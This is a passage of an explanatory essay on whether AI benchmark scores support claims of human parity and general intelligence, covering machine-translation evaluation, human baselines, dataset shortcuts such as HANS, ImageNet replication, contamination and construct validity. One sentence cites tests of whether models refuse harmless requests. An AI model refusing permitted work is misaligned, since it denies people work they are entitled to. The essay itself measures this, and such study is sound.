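| Quality judged | Text shown | Preferred the machine | No preference | Preferred the human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy | Sentence | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy | Document | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency | Sentence | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency | Document | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The top row is the closest to Microsoft's own set-up. Raters chose the machine slightly more often, but the difference was not significant, which is consistent with the parity claim. Raters who judged the same quality on whole documents significantly preferred the human translations. If an article mentions a product five times and a system translates its name in three different ways, each sentence may look fine on its own, but someone reading the article will be confused about how many products there are. A rater who sees only one sentence can't notice this. The system had translated one sentence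 at a time, so testing single sentences happened to hide the errors it was most likely to make.

In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Toral, Castilho and colleagues noted that half of the "Chinese" sentences in the test set came from English news and had been translated into Chinese to build the test. Translated text tends to be simpler and closer to the structure of the original language, so translating it back into English is easier than translating something a Chinese journalist wrote. When Toral and colleagues kept only the sentences originally written in Chinese, the human translations were significantly better than the machine translations.

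They also compared professional translators with non-experts as raters. The professionals agreed with one another more and separated the human translations from the machine ones more clearly. Finally, the researchers found serious faults in some of the human translations, which suggests that the professional translators Microsoft hired had not set an especially high standard.

The two re-evaluations do not show that the original ratings were wrong. Bilingual crowd workers did give the machine's translations about the same marks as the professionals' translations, but they saw one sentence at a time, and half of the source sentences had themselves been translated into Chinese. That result does not support the title of Microsoft's paper, which refers to news translation in general. A newspaper replacing its translators would need whole articles translated from text originally written in Chinese.

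### Why "no significant difference" is not equality

Microsoft's criterion has a further problem, which would remain even with perfect raters and texts. A significance test assumes that two things are equal and checks whether the data make that implausible. If they don't, the two may really be equal, or there may be too few data to detect a difference.

Suppose people prefer human translations 60% of the time. In a study with 20 judgements, the most likely result is 12 for the human and 8 for the machine, which is not significant because a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about half the time. In a study with 2,000 judgements, the same preference would produce a split of about 1,200 to 800, which is overwhelming evidence against equality. Under the criterion that Hassan and colleagues used, the same machine translations would therefore count as reaching human parity in the small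 study but not in the large one. Careless raters have a similar effect, since random marks make any real difference harder to detect.

For example, in the sentence-level result for adequacy, the translators chose the machine translation 103 times and the human translation 86 times, leaving out ties. These numbers are compatible with a true preference for the machine of about 47% to 62%, so the machine translation could be slightly worse than the human one or clearly better.

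Researchers can use an *equivalence test* to show that two things are about equal. Before the study, they set the largest difference they would consider too small to matter. For instance, they might count a preference between 45% and 55% as equal. They then claim equivalence only if the whole range compatible with the data lies inside those limits. A range of 47% to 62% does not, so that result would be undecided. This method rightly makes equivalence harder to establish with a small or noisy study.

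Microsoft's study collected thousands of ratings, so sample size was probably not its main weakness. Because raters judged sentences in isolation, more ratings would have made the sentence-level comparison more precise without revealing inconsistencies across an article.

### What a human baseline should report

In all three cases, readers needed to know how the researchers had obtained the human score to understand what beating it meant. Several recent papers set out what researchers should disclose. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard for tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, but most of its requirements for human baselines would suit any subject. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) focuses on tests where people legitimately disagree about the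 answers.

Ying and colleagues had 117 people answer 30 questions from each of nine benchmarks on topics such as humour, morality and other people's beliefs. Each question had one official answer, and people agreed with it 69.7% of the time on average. On a task about telling supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, they agreed 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. The benchmark labels the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" unsupportive, but people gave it an average of 69 out of 100 for supportiveness. A system that scored 100% on this task would be far above the human baseline while disagreeing with most people.

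The researchers chose subjective topics, so the 69.7% figure is weak evidence about benchmarks in subjects such as mathematics. They also distinguish *human-level* performance, which means matching people's accuracy, from *human-like* performance, which includes making similar mistakes and being unsure about similar questions. Claims of human parity usually concern only accuracy, and even accuracy is not meaningful if people disagree with the answers scored as correct.

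Between them, these papers and the re-examination by Declerck and colleagues suggest that a human baseline should come with the following information:

- **The people:** how many took part, how the researchers recruited them, and what relevant training or expertise they had. *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology* (2023) adds that researchers should name the population, because volunteers from rich Western countries do not represent everyone.
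- **The test:** whether people answered the same questions as the system, and how any sample or change of format might affect the comparison.
- **The conditions:** instructions, practice, pay, time allowed, time actually taken, and tools such as a web search.
- **The calculation:** whether the score is an average, a majority vote or the best individual's result, with a margin of error and the same metric for people and systems.
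- **The individual answers:** these allow others to recalculate the score and to see where people disagreed. For subjective questions, the spread of answers should replace the single official one.

McCaslin and colleagues illustrate their standard with an invented example in which fifteen scientists with doctorates have eight hours for a test and earn $200 an hour, plus bonuses for high scores. The scientists take an average of seven and a half minutes per question, compared with the 24 seconds recommended to SQuAD's workers.

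Current practice mostly falls short of this. SuperGLUE documents its own workers fairly well but inherited baselines with gaps. Ying and colleagues say that a surprising number of newer tests claim to measure human-like performance without any human data. According to McCaslin and colleagues, companies' reports on new models sometimes describe a score as above the human average without making clear how expert those humans were. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three reports from the spring of 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences, though it covered only chemical and biological tests. There are better examples, such as the project described in *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which compares models with human participants on a large scale under the same experimental conditions.

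Cost is one obstacle. Paying the fifteen scientists in the invented example would cost $24,000 before bonuses if they used all their time, for a single benchmark that systems might saturate as quickly as they did GLUE. McCaslin and colleagues accept that a human baseline is sometimes too expensive, or pointless because systems are already far ahead of experts. In those cases, they want the report to explain why there is no baseline and offer another way to interpret the score.

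## Why a high score may not show the ability the test is named after

*Nature* covered Stanford University's 2024 AI Index, a yearly report, under the headline "AI now beats humans at basic tasks". The evidence was a set of benchmarks with labels such as "Image Classification" and "Reading Comprehension". Melanie Mitchell replied in an essay, *"AI now beats humans at basic tasks": Really?*, that beating people on a benchmark named after a general ability is not the same as beating them at that ability. The name only describes what the benchmark's makers hoped it would test.

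Her point would stand even if every answer key were correct and every human baseline fair. She mentions a system that was good at spotting malignant skin tumours in photographs, partly because it had learned to detect rulers, which were less likely to appear in photographs of harmless tumours. The system did score well on those photographs, but it would probably have been unreliable for a doctor who put a ruler beside every mole.

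### Answering without reading the question

In a *natural language inference* test, a system reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. RTE, one of the SuperGLUE tasks, is such a test. To build a much larger one called SNLI, researchers showed crowd workers the caption of a photograph and asked them to write three sentences: one definitely true, one that might be true, and one definitely false.

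The second sentence alone should not reveal the answer, because whether it follows depends on the first. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on only the second sentences. It still chose the right answer 67% of the time on SNLI, where always giving the most common answer would score 34%. On MultiNLI (or MNLI), a similar test with more varied text, it scored about 53%, compared with 35% for the most common answer. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested ten datasets in the same way. On six of them, a model that saw only the second sentence did significantly better than always giving the most common answer.

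The crowd workers had left clues without meaning to. Someone who has to write a false sentence quickly often adds "not" or "nobody", or says that the people in the picture are sleeping, which contradicts almost any activity. The word "cat" also became a sign of a false sentence, probably because so many of the photographs showed dogs. Workers tended to add a reason or a detail to sentences that might be true, which made those sentences longer. The instructions may have contributed to these clues. Their example of a true sentence about two dogs running through a field was "There are animals outdoors", and "animal" and "outdoors" were among the words most strongly associated with true sentences.

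Gururangan and colleagues then retested three of the best systems of the time, which did see both sentences. The strongest scored 86.5% on SNLI overall, with 93.4% on the items that the simple classifier had solved and 72.7% on the rest. Since 72.7% is far better than guessing among three answers, the system must have been comparing the two sentences to some extent, but it was much worse at this than its overall score suggested.

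Deleting the easy items would not fix the benchmark. If the researchers removed every false sentence containing "no", the word would appear only in sentences with the other two answers and become a clue to those instead. Some easy items are also good questions, such as those that depend on a dog being an animal.

### One item from HANS

A system that reads both sentences can still take a shortcut. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that systems trained on MNLI were answering that the second sentence follows from the first whenever all its words appear in the first. They built a test called HANS to find out. The two items below show the idea.

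| First sentence | Second sentence | Does it follow? | Answer from the word-overlap rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge was paid by the actor. | The actor paid the judge. | Yes | Yes |
| The actor was paid by the judge. | The actor paid the judge. | No | Yes |

In both rows, every word of the second sentence also appears in the first, so the rule gives "yes" twice. A reader who understands "was paid by" works out who handed over the money and answers "yes" to the first item and "no" to the second. If a test contained only items like the first, nobody could distinguish this reader from the rule by their answers.

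MNLI comes close to being such a test. Among the training examples where the words overlap completely, McCoy and colleagues counted 2,158 that fit the rule and 261 that break it, so the rule is right for 89% of them. About half of the exceptions have "not" or a similar word in the first sentence only. A system could handle those by adding a second crude rule about negation, without working out who did what to whom.

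HANS has 30,000 items generated from templates, and half of them break the rule. McCoy and colleagues tested four systems that had done well on MNLI, including BERT, a leading language model of the time, which had scored 84%. On HANS, all four nearly always answered correctly when the second sentence followed from the first. When it did not, they were right less than 10% of the time in most cases, where random guessing would give 50%. BERT failed every item that only swapped the two people, as in "The doctor saw the lawyer" and "The lawyer saw the doctor".

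HANS is also harder for people than MNLI. Crowd workers scored 76% on a sample of it, and three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well whether the right answer was yes or no, so the word-overlap rule probably did not cause their mistakes.

The researchers then added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS to the training data, an increase of about 8%, and retrained the systems. Most now did very well on HANS, but BERT's MNLI score only went from 84.1% to 84.4%. On the MNLI leaderboard alone, the two versions of BERT would have looked nearly identical, even though one failed almost completely on sentences that the other could handle. But when the researchers left some sentence types out of the extra training, the retrained BERT handled some of them correctly and still used crude rules for others.

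### A cat with an elephant's skin

Image systems can also get the right answer in an unexpected way. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the surface of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. (CNNs, or convolutional neural networks, are the type that won the ImageNet contest from 2012 on.) They asked people, who saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, and four networks trained on ImageNet to sort the pictures into 16 categories.

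In a test using images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, people chose the shape in 96% of the answers that matched either one. ResNet-50, a network from the family that beat the human annotator in 2015, chose the shape in only 22% of such answers. For example, it classified a cat with the texture of elephant skin as an elephant.

Such a picture has no correct answer, and the researchers told the participants so. The experiment shows a difference in method, and texture is reasonable to rely on, because in ordinary photographs elephant skin nearly always belongs to an elephant. A network restricted to patches of nine by nine pixels, too small to show the shape of anything, still had a top-5 accuracy of 70% on ImageNet. So a good ImageNet score does not require seeing shapes, though most people would expect "object recognition" to include that.

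The preference for texture came from the training pictures rather than the type of network. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which removed the useful textures but kept the shapes. ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose the shape 81% of the time. It also coped better with almost every kind of image distortion they tried, which is the best reason to think that relying on texture was a weakness and not just a different way of seeing. Again, the benchmark score barely changed. A version trained on both sets of pictures, then trained further on the originals, had a top-5 accuracy of 93.3% on ImageNet, compared with 92.9% for the ordinary network.

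### New pictures of the same kind

A system might also do well only on pictures very like those in the benchmark. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) repeated the original procedure for building the test set as closely as they could. They searched the photo site Flickr for pictures uploaded in about the same period, paid crowd workers to check them using the same instructions, and collected 10,000 new test pictures for the same 1,000 categories.

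Every system Recht and colleagues tested did worse on the new pictures. The best system's top-1 accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet's fell from 56.5% to 44.0%. The best system's top-5 accuracy fell by six points, which they equate with about five years of progress.

Chance could not explain this, since with 10,000 pictures it moves a score by about one point. The obvious suspect was that researchers had spent years adjusting their systems to the same test pictures. In that case, later systems, which had had the most adjusting, should have lost the most. They lost slightly less. The scores fell close to a straight line:

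new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A system that scored 70% on the old pictures would be expected to score 57.5% on the new ones, and a system that scored 80% would be expected to score 68.6%. A system ten points better on the old test would therefore be expected to do about eleven points better on the new one. The ranking of the systems also hardly changed. The top system on the old test came third on the new one, the fourth came first, and AlexNet stayed in 64th place.

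This is good evidence that the progress was real. Over the years that researchers worked to raise ImageNet scores, their systems also got better at recognising other pictures, by at least as much as the scores rose.

The same study weakens the claim of human parity. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, because they could recover the original scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest pictures they had collected. But the people Shankar and colleagues tested did no worse on the new set, so the pictures were harder only for machines. Such a change leaves the ranking of systems intact because their scores all drop together, but it makes a comparison with people unreliable because that comparison depends on the level of the scores. Small decisions about which pictures to keep had moved that level by more than ten points.

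The makers of ObjectNet changed the conditions much more. According to *Spoken ObjectNet* (2021), they collected new photographs instead of using ones from the internet, and controlled the camera's viewpoint. The pictures show ordinary indoor objects, and 113 of the categories overlap with ImageNet's. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) reports that recognition scores fell by about 40 to 45%.

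Some of that fall may be due to cluttered images. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) points out that ImageNet pictures often show a single object, while ObjectNet scenes contain several, and that the original study gave systems the whole scene instead of just the object in question. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) had already made the same objection, and argued that finding an object in a scene and naming an isolated object are distinct tasks. The objection is fair for an engineer comparing methods, but it is less helpful to anyone claiming that machines recognise objects as well as people do, because people can recognise a teapot on a crowded table.

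ImageNet is narrow in other ways that a fresh sample from the same source would not reveal. Raji and colleagues cite findings that 45% of its pictures came from the United States and about 1% each from China and India. A version built from Hindi searches would have quite different pictures for "wedding" and even "spice".

### Questions the model has seen before

Contamination became a larger problem when developers began to train language models on text from much of the internet, where many benchmarks and their answers are available. Outsiders usually can't check for it. Mitchell notes that OpenAI, for example, has not released information about the training data of its most advanced models. Training on questions that only resemble the test's can also raise a model's score, because the model can reuse a familiar pattern of steps even if it couldn't work out an unfamiliar one.

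One check is to write new questions. GSM8K is a widely used set of grade-school arithmetic word problems. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) introduced GSM1k, a set of new problems in the same style. A model should score about the same on both sets if it has learned to solve such problems, and lower on GSM1k if it partly remembers GSM8K. Some families of models scored noticeably lower on GSM1k, but the leading models of the time showed little sign of a drop. An easier check is to change details that should not matter. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, mentions several studies in which rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, shifted scores drastically.

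Developers can also train towards a test without using any of its items. SWE-bench gives a model real faults in software projects to repair and runs tests to check whether the repairs work. In *The Benchmark Trap*, Branford and Kraft (2026) report a suspicion that some developers choose training examples that closely resemble SWE-bench's, which would have effects similar to memorising it. They offer no proof, and such training is hard to distinguish from legitimate practice, since working on realistic faults is also a sensible way to get better at repairing software.

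In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 of these problems that people had already checked once. The audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 82 of them (59.4%) had tests that rejected correct repairs. Those 82 problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. Such tests can reward memory over skill, because a model that remembers the original repair will pass, while one that writes its own correct repair may fail. A second OpenAI audit in 2026 also found broken items in SWE-bench Pro.

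Money and publicity make it harder to judge what a high score shows. Branford and Kraft describe how OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems, and then advertised its o3 model with a score on it. OpenAI and Epoch AI, the organisation that built the benchmark, had agreed to keep their partnership secret until the model's release, and only a verbal agreement barred OpenAI from training on the problems. Branford and Kraft's claim that such behaviour invalidates the idea of evaluation seems too strong, as their account gives no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement. But readers were unknowingly relying on OpenAI's word that it had not.

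Branford and Kraft also quote Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, who said that the results for the company's Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit". The team had used different models for different benchmarks. Every score may have been accurate, but no single model achieved all of them.

### Construct validity as the general remedy

Researchers can deal with each of these faults separately, by balancing the clues, collecting new pictures or keeping the questions secret. Psychologists have a more general approach, because they have long had to measure things they can't observe directly, such as personality. They ask for evidence of construct validity, meaning that a test measures what it is named after.

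Branford and Kraft describe a version of this approach for AI that Wallach and colleagues proposed in 2025. It starts from a loose idea such as "mathematical ability", which means different things to an engineer who needs correct sums and to a psychologist who wants to compare machine and human thinking. The researcher must choose one definition for one purpose, design a test to fit it, and only then collect scores, whereas many benchmarks were built in nearly the opposite order.

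Raji and colleagues give GLUE as an example. Its makers informally surveyed colleagues for ideas, received about 30 proposals, and dropped many for practical reasons such as licences or awkward file formats. The remaining tasks reflected what interested language researchers at the time. They did not systematically cover the skills that understanding a language requires, and included little on negation or on what speakers imply without saying. Raji and colleagues do not think adding more tasks would help, because they reject any finite set of items as a measure of a general ability. They would keep benchmarks for well-defined practical jobs and study broader abilities by other means, such as test items that probe one skill at a time, error analysis, and experiments that remove parts of a system to see what each contributes.

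Companies can make stronger claims about a score than their researchers do. Microsoft's researchers were cautious about DeBERTa's SuperGLUE score, but the company called it "an important milestone toward general AI" in its announcement.

The argument of Raji and colleagues may also rule out tests that work, since every test is finite. Driving examiners draw reasonable conclusions about how someone will drive on roads that were not in the test, because they know roughly what driving involves and choose the test to sample it. Raji and colleagues are right that nobody had done this for "language understanding", but that is a reason to define and sample the ability better, not evidence that it can't be done.

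Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, examined how often benchmark makers do this work. They narrowed 46,114 papers from leading conferences down to 445 that introduced a benchmark for language models, and had 29 experts answer a fixed set of questions about each.

- 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but almost half of those definitions were contested. Only about four in ten papers therefore had a widely accepted definition.
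- 27% relied at least partly on items that happened to be easy to obtain.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.
- 53% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what they said it did.

When two of the experts coded the same paper, their agreement was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance). The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but a few points' difference would not change the general picture.

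Bean and colleagues recommend defining the ability and stating what the definition leaves out, sampling items that represent the whole task, and separately measuring any other skills the items require. If a model fails a reasoning question because it didn't produce the required file format, the failure doesn't show that it reasons badly. As an example of convenient items that mislead, they cite questions from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators. The numbers in these questions are chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score would not predict how it handles large numbers.

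### Checking the labels against the scores

Researchers can also test validity with existing scores. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank models similarly, and a benchmark that measures something else should produce a less similar ranking. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, applied this idea to 53 models and 56 benchmarks. Seventeen of the benchmarks tested capabilities such as reasoning and knowledge, and 39 tested aspects of safety. The researchers grouped the benchmarks by what their makers said they measured and compared the model rankings.

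The capability benchmarks ranked models similarly, almost regardless of which capability they were labelled as testing. A model's rank on a reasoning test predicted its rank on a knowledge test about as well as it predicted its rank on another reasoning test. Summarisation was the only exception. In a subset of benchmarks with varied formats, sharing an answer format (such as multiple choice, or free text marked by another language model) predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as sharing a concept label.

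Some tests seemed to be mislabeled. BBQ is a test of social bias, with items such as "Maria and John often go to the gym together. Who is strong?" The right answer is that one can't tell. A prejudiced model might answer "John", but so might a model that is bad at noticing missing information. Models' accuracy on BBQ correlated more closely with their ranks on reasoning tests than with their ranks on other bias tests. Desai and colleagues add that BBQ is often the only measure of bias that companies report for new models.

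The method can also confirm a label. Tests of whether a model refuses dangerous requests and tests of whether it refuses harmless ones gave nearly opposite rankings, which is what their makers intended. But the method has a limit that the researchers acknowledge. If some models are simply better than others at nearly everything, all capability rankings will look alike, even if reasoning and knowledge are different things. (Tall people have both longer arms and longer legs, and nobody concludes that arms are legs.)

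Kearns, whose thesis became public in February 2026, tries to deal with this problem. He starts from the idea that many mathematics benchmarks together should give a better estimate of mathematical ability than any one alone, because their separate errors will partly cancel out. Psychologists' usual method is *factor analysis*, which looks for a small number of hidden abilities that would explain a large table of scores. When researchers apply it to language models, the main "ability" it finds is largely a stand-in for model size. Computer scientists have a rival method that predicts scores from size, but it treats every score as exact and so counts the quirks of particular benchmarks as abilities.

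Kearns's *structured capabilities model* combines the two. In it, an AI model's size influences its abilities, its abilities influence its scores, and each score also contains some error. Fitted to results from a public leaderboard, it explained them more simply than factor analysis and predicted scores on benchmarks left out of the fitting more accurately than the method based on size. This is one master's thesis using one leaderboard, so others need to repeat the work. Averaging scores also cancels errors only if the errors are unrelated. If a model has seen the answers to ten mathematics benchmarks, averaging its scores on them will not remove the error.

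### How far newer models have closed the gaps

The best-known shortcut experiments are from 2018 and 2019, so one can reasonably object that they describe obsolete systems. BERT learned natural language inference from MNLI's training examples, so it learned the habits of the people who wrote them. By contrast, all 53 models in the study by Desai and colleagues answered without first seeing any example questions. A clue left by one group of crowd workers is less likely to help a model tested this way, unless the benchmark was in its training data.

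The agreement among capability benchmarks in 2026 also supports this reply. Desai and colleagues found that a model's rank on one benchmark was a good guide to its rank on others, even when they looked only at the 26 models released after October 2024. This would be unlikely if models owed their scores mainly to clues or leaked answers peculiar to each benchmark. Some apparent weaknesses in models have also turned out to be faults in the tests, as Kisel and colleagues found in 2026 with corrected ImageNet labels.

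Shortcuts have not disappeared, however. In *Leaving the Barn Door Open for Clever Hans*, Pacchiardi, Cheke and colleagues (2024) took 19 multiple-choice benchmarks for language models and tried to predict the answers from simple features of the text, mostly counts of words and word pairs. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its questioners' body language.) On several benchmarks these predictors did clearly better than chance, although they could not do the reasoning the questions called for. Some of the 44 language models the researchers examined also did better on the questions the predictors got right, but others did not, and the researchers call their evidence inconclusive.

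The newer evidence suggests that a model that comes first on a reasoning benchmark will probably do well on many other capability tests too. The reasoning benchmark therefore doesn't show whether the model is better at reasoning in particular or just stronger overall.

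## From success at many tasks to general intelligence: the argument and its critics

Even if a model has every ability its benchmarks are named after, calling it generally intelligent goes beyond the results, because that claim also covers tasks nobody tested. People routinely make this kind of inference about one another and are usually right, but researchers disagree about whether it is justified for machines.

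### Why the inference usually works for people

An employer who hires someone based on a written test relies on human abilities tending to correlate. In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one intelligence test tended to do well on others that seemed unrelated. He proposed that a common factor, now known as *g*, contributed to all the results. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) compares *g* to physical fitness. People's results in sprinting, swimming and sit-ups would also correlate, so a good sprinter is probably a better swimmer than most. But even the fittest person could not survive on the surface of Venus, and Chollet thinks human intelligence is "general" only in the same limited sense.

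The employer also relies on how people acquire skills. Nobody is born knowing chess, so strong players must have learned it, using memory, planning and concentration that would also help them learn accountancy. Chollet, then at Google, argues that this is why people are right to treat a person's skill at chess as a sign of intelligence.

Both are facts about human beings, and someone would have to check whether they also hold for machines. Intelligence tests also depend on people not having practised the questions, which is difficult to guarantee for a program. Chollet's example is ANALOGY, a program from the 1960s that could solve a type of geometric puzzle used in intelligence tests. A child who solves such puzzles easily is probably quick at other things too, but ANALOGY could do nothing else, because its programmer had worked out a method for those puzzles and coded it.

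### How developers can buy skill

Chollet says that developers can make a program skilled at a task by building in their own knowledge, as ANALOGY's programmer did, or by adding training data. He imagines a program that stores a huge number of situations from a video game, each with the right move. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and makes the same move. The developers can run the game as often as they like to collect more situations, so they can make the program as good at that game as they want, but it still couldn't play a different one.

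His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat some of the best human players of the video game Dota 2 after training on the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, people who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also play only a restricted version, with 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

Chollet concludes that no single task can demonstrate intelligence, unless the task is itself to learn a wide range of new tasks. He doesn't think combining many tasks into a suite such as GLUE helps much, because the developers know all the tasks in advance and can prepare the system for each one. A convincing test would use situations that neither the system nor its developers had met before. The test must be new to the developers too because a program made of hand-written rules may never have "seen" any examples, even though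 its programmer studied thousands. Chollet went on to propose a measure of learning efficiency and a test called ARC-AGI.

Chollet also thought that the neural networks of 2019 worked much like his imaginary game-playing program and needed examples of nearly every kind of situation. That claim is less convincing now, because people use language models for many tasks that no developer had in mind, and stored examples are a poor explanation for success when none of them resemble the task. But his main argument does not depend on that claim. If developers knew about a task in advance, a high score on it could still be due to preparation. It is also hard to say which tasks are new to a model trained on much of the internet.

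### Block's machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block took the idea of stored answers to its limit to argue against the view that a machine is intelligent if it can hold a sensible conversation. This view goes back to Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 that a judge should exchange typed messages with a hidden person and a hidden machine and try to tell which was which.

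Block imagined that programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. When a judge types a first message, a machine looks up all the conversations that begin with it, picks one, and sends the next line. After the judge's second message, the machine looks for conversations that begin with the three lines so far, and so on. Its replies would always be sensible, but Block thought that it had no more intelligence than a toaster and that all the intelligence belonged to the programmers.

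No one could build this machine. If the judge can choose from just 1,000 messages at each turn, a conversation of 20 turns can go 10⁶⁰ ways, billions of times the number of atoms in the Earth. Block knew this but did not think it mattered, because he was asking what intelligence is. If an unintelligent machine could in principle produce the same conversation as an intelligent person, producing it cannot be all there is to intelligence.

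Block's argument rules out defining intelligence by conversational behavior, but it does not show that conversation is poor evidence of intelligence. Since the full table cannot exist, a real machine that talks sensibly for an hour must produce its replies in some other way, which might deserve to count as intelligence. Small tables are a more practical worry, because a benchmark may have only 500 items and a model can easily store the answers.

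### Performance and competence

Cognitive scientists distinguish *competence*, what someone knows or can do, from *performance*, what they do on a particular occasion. A tired speaker who garbles a sentence still knows the grammar. The psychologist Chaz Firestone applied this distinction to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020).

One of Firestone's examples involves pictures that look like meaningless patterns to people but that an image-recognition network confidently labels as objects, such as an armadillo. The network had to choose a label from its list and could not answer "a meaningless pattern", so its labels do not by themselves show that it sees the pictures completely differently from people. When Firestone and Zhenglong Zhou gave people a choice of labels and asked them to guess the network's answer, the participants did much better than chance.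 Firestone recommends putting similar limits on people and machines before concluding that they differ in ability.

Language models' trouble counting the r's in "strawberry" may be a similar case. These models receive text in chunks that often contain several letters, so the mistake is weak evidence that they can't count.

A test score can overstate a system's competence as well as understate it. BERT scored well on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, but its results on HANS showed that it had been relying on words the two sentences shared. Researchers have to change the test conditions to detect either kind of error.

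### How much a pass should count

The following example uses invented numbers to show how much the meaning of a test result depends on which other systems could pass. Suppose 100 of 1,000 candidate systems are generally intelligent, and each of these has a 90% chance of passing a certain test. The table compares a situation in which only 1% of the other candidates pass with one in which 80% pass because their developers trained them for the test.

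| | 1% of the others pass | 80% of the others pass |
|---|---|---|
| General candidates that pass (out of 100) | 90 | 90 |
| Other candidates that pass (out of 900) | 9 | 720 |
| Chance that a candidate that passes is general | 90/99, about 91% | 90/810, about 11% |

The test and the general candidates are the same in both columns. A pass raises the probability from 10% to 91% in the first case and barely changes it in the second. In general,

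odds after a pass = odds before × (chance that a general candidate passes / chance that another candidate passes)

The odds start at 1 to 9. Multiplying them by the fraction gives 10 to 1 in the first case, where the fraction is 90, and 1 to 8 in the second, where it is 1.125.

Adding more tests may do little to settle the question. If the 80% pass rate applied to each test independently, ten passes would raise the probability to about 27%. But if the 720 candidates passed because their developers had trained them for the whole suite, they will pass the other tests too. If the 90 general candidates also keep passing, the probability stays at 11% however many tests there are. One test that nobody could prepare for would help far more. If 90% of the remaining general candidates passed it and only 1% of the others did, the probability would rise to about 92%.

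Real models show a similar pattern, since Desai and colleagues found that those that rank high on one capability benchmark tend to rank high on the rest. A broad underlying ability would produce this result, but so would a large effort to prepare for benchmarks in general. Much of the dispute about AGI comes down to how likely a system without general intelligence would be to get the same results. (The example also assumes that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. Chollet rejects this and treats it as a matter of degree.)

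### The case that general intelligence is already here

In February 2026 *Nature* published *Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear*, a commentary by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, computer science and linguistics. They answered yes. *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, published in Noema, had already made the claim about earlier language models, comparing them to ENIAC, a computer from 1945 that was slow and unreliable by later standards but already general-purpose.

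Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They assume that ordinary people have it, so any requirement that ordinary people fail must be too strict. Erika Johnson, who described the commentary for the University of California, lists four things that they say general intelligence does not require:

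- Perfection, since even experts make mistakes in their own subjects.
- Mastery of every task, which no person has.
- A human way of thinking, since the brain may be only one of several designs that work.
- Superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond those of people.

Chen and colleagues then consider three levels of evidence. The first is roughly what Turing's test requires, such as basic literacy and adequate conversation. The second is expert performance, including gold-medal results in olympiads, PhD-level problems in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The third is superhuman performance, such as revolutionary scientific discoveries. They say that the best language models have reached the first two levels and do not need to reach the third, because hardly any people do. For the first level, Johnson cites a March 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5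 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they did the real people.

The commentary also answers ten objections. The table lists six of them, as reported by ZDNet Korea and in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, where readers quoted several of the answers at length.

| Objection | Answer by Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Language models only recombine their training data. | They solve new, unpublished mathematics problems, and training in coding improves their reasoning in other areas. |
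| They have no model of the world. | Having one only requires predicting what would happen if things were different. They know that a glass dropped on tiles will break and a pillow won't. |
| They have no body. | People would call an alien intelligent if it could only communicate by radio. |
| They have no goals of their own. | An oracle that only answered questions could still be intelligent. |
| They make things up. | People have false memories and state them with confidence. |
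| They need far more data than a child. | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one of equal strength who took one. |

Their argument depends on judging people and machines by the same standard. They argue that we call other people intelligent without looking inside their heads, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than language models have now produced.

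### Where the case is weakest

The philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to this equal treatment in the comments on Daily Nous. He gives the example of a shopper who can tell at a glance that a piece of fruit grew on a tree. If the shopper learns that many people have been working hard to make imitation fruit, and that the shop may stock some of it, a glance is no longer enough, and wanting a closer look isn't prejudice. Maudlin says it likewise matters whether an answer came from an unaided person or from a machine that a large team built to produce such answers. Vannacci, in *Intelligenza umana e LLM*, also denies that the human mind and language models are directly comparable.

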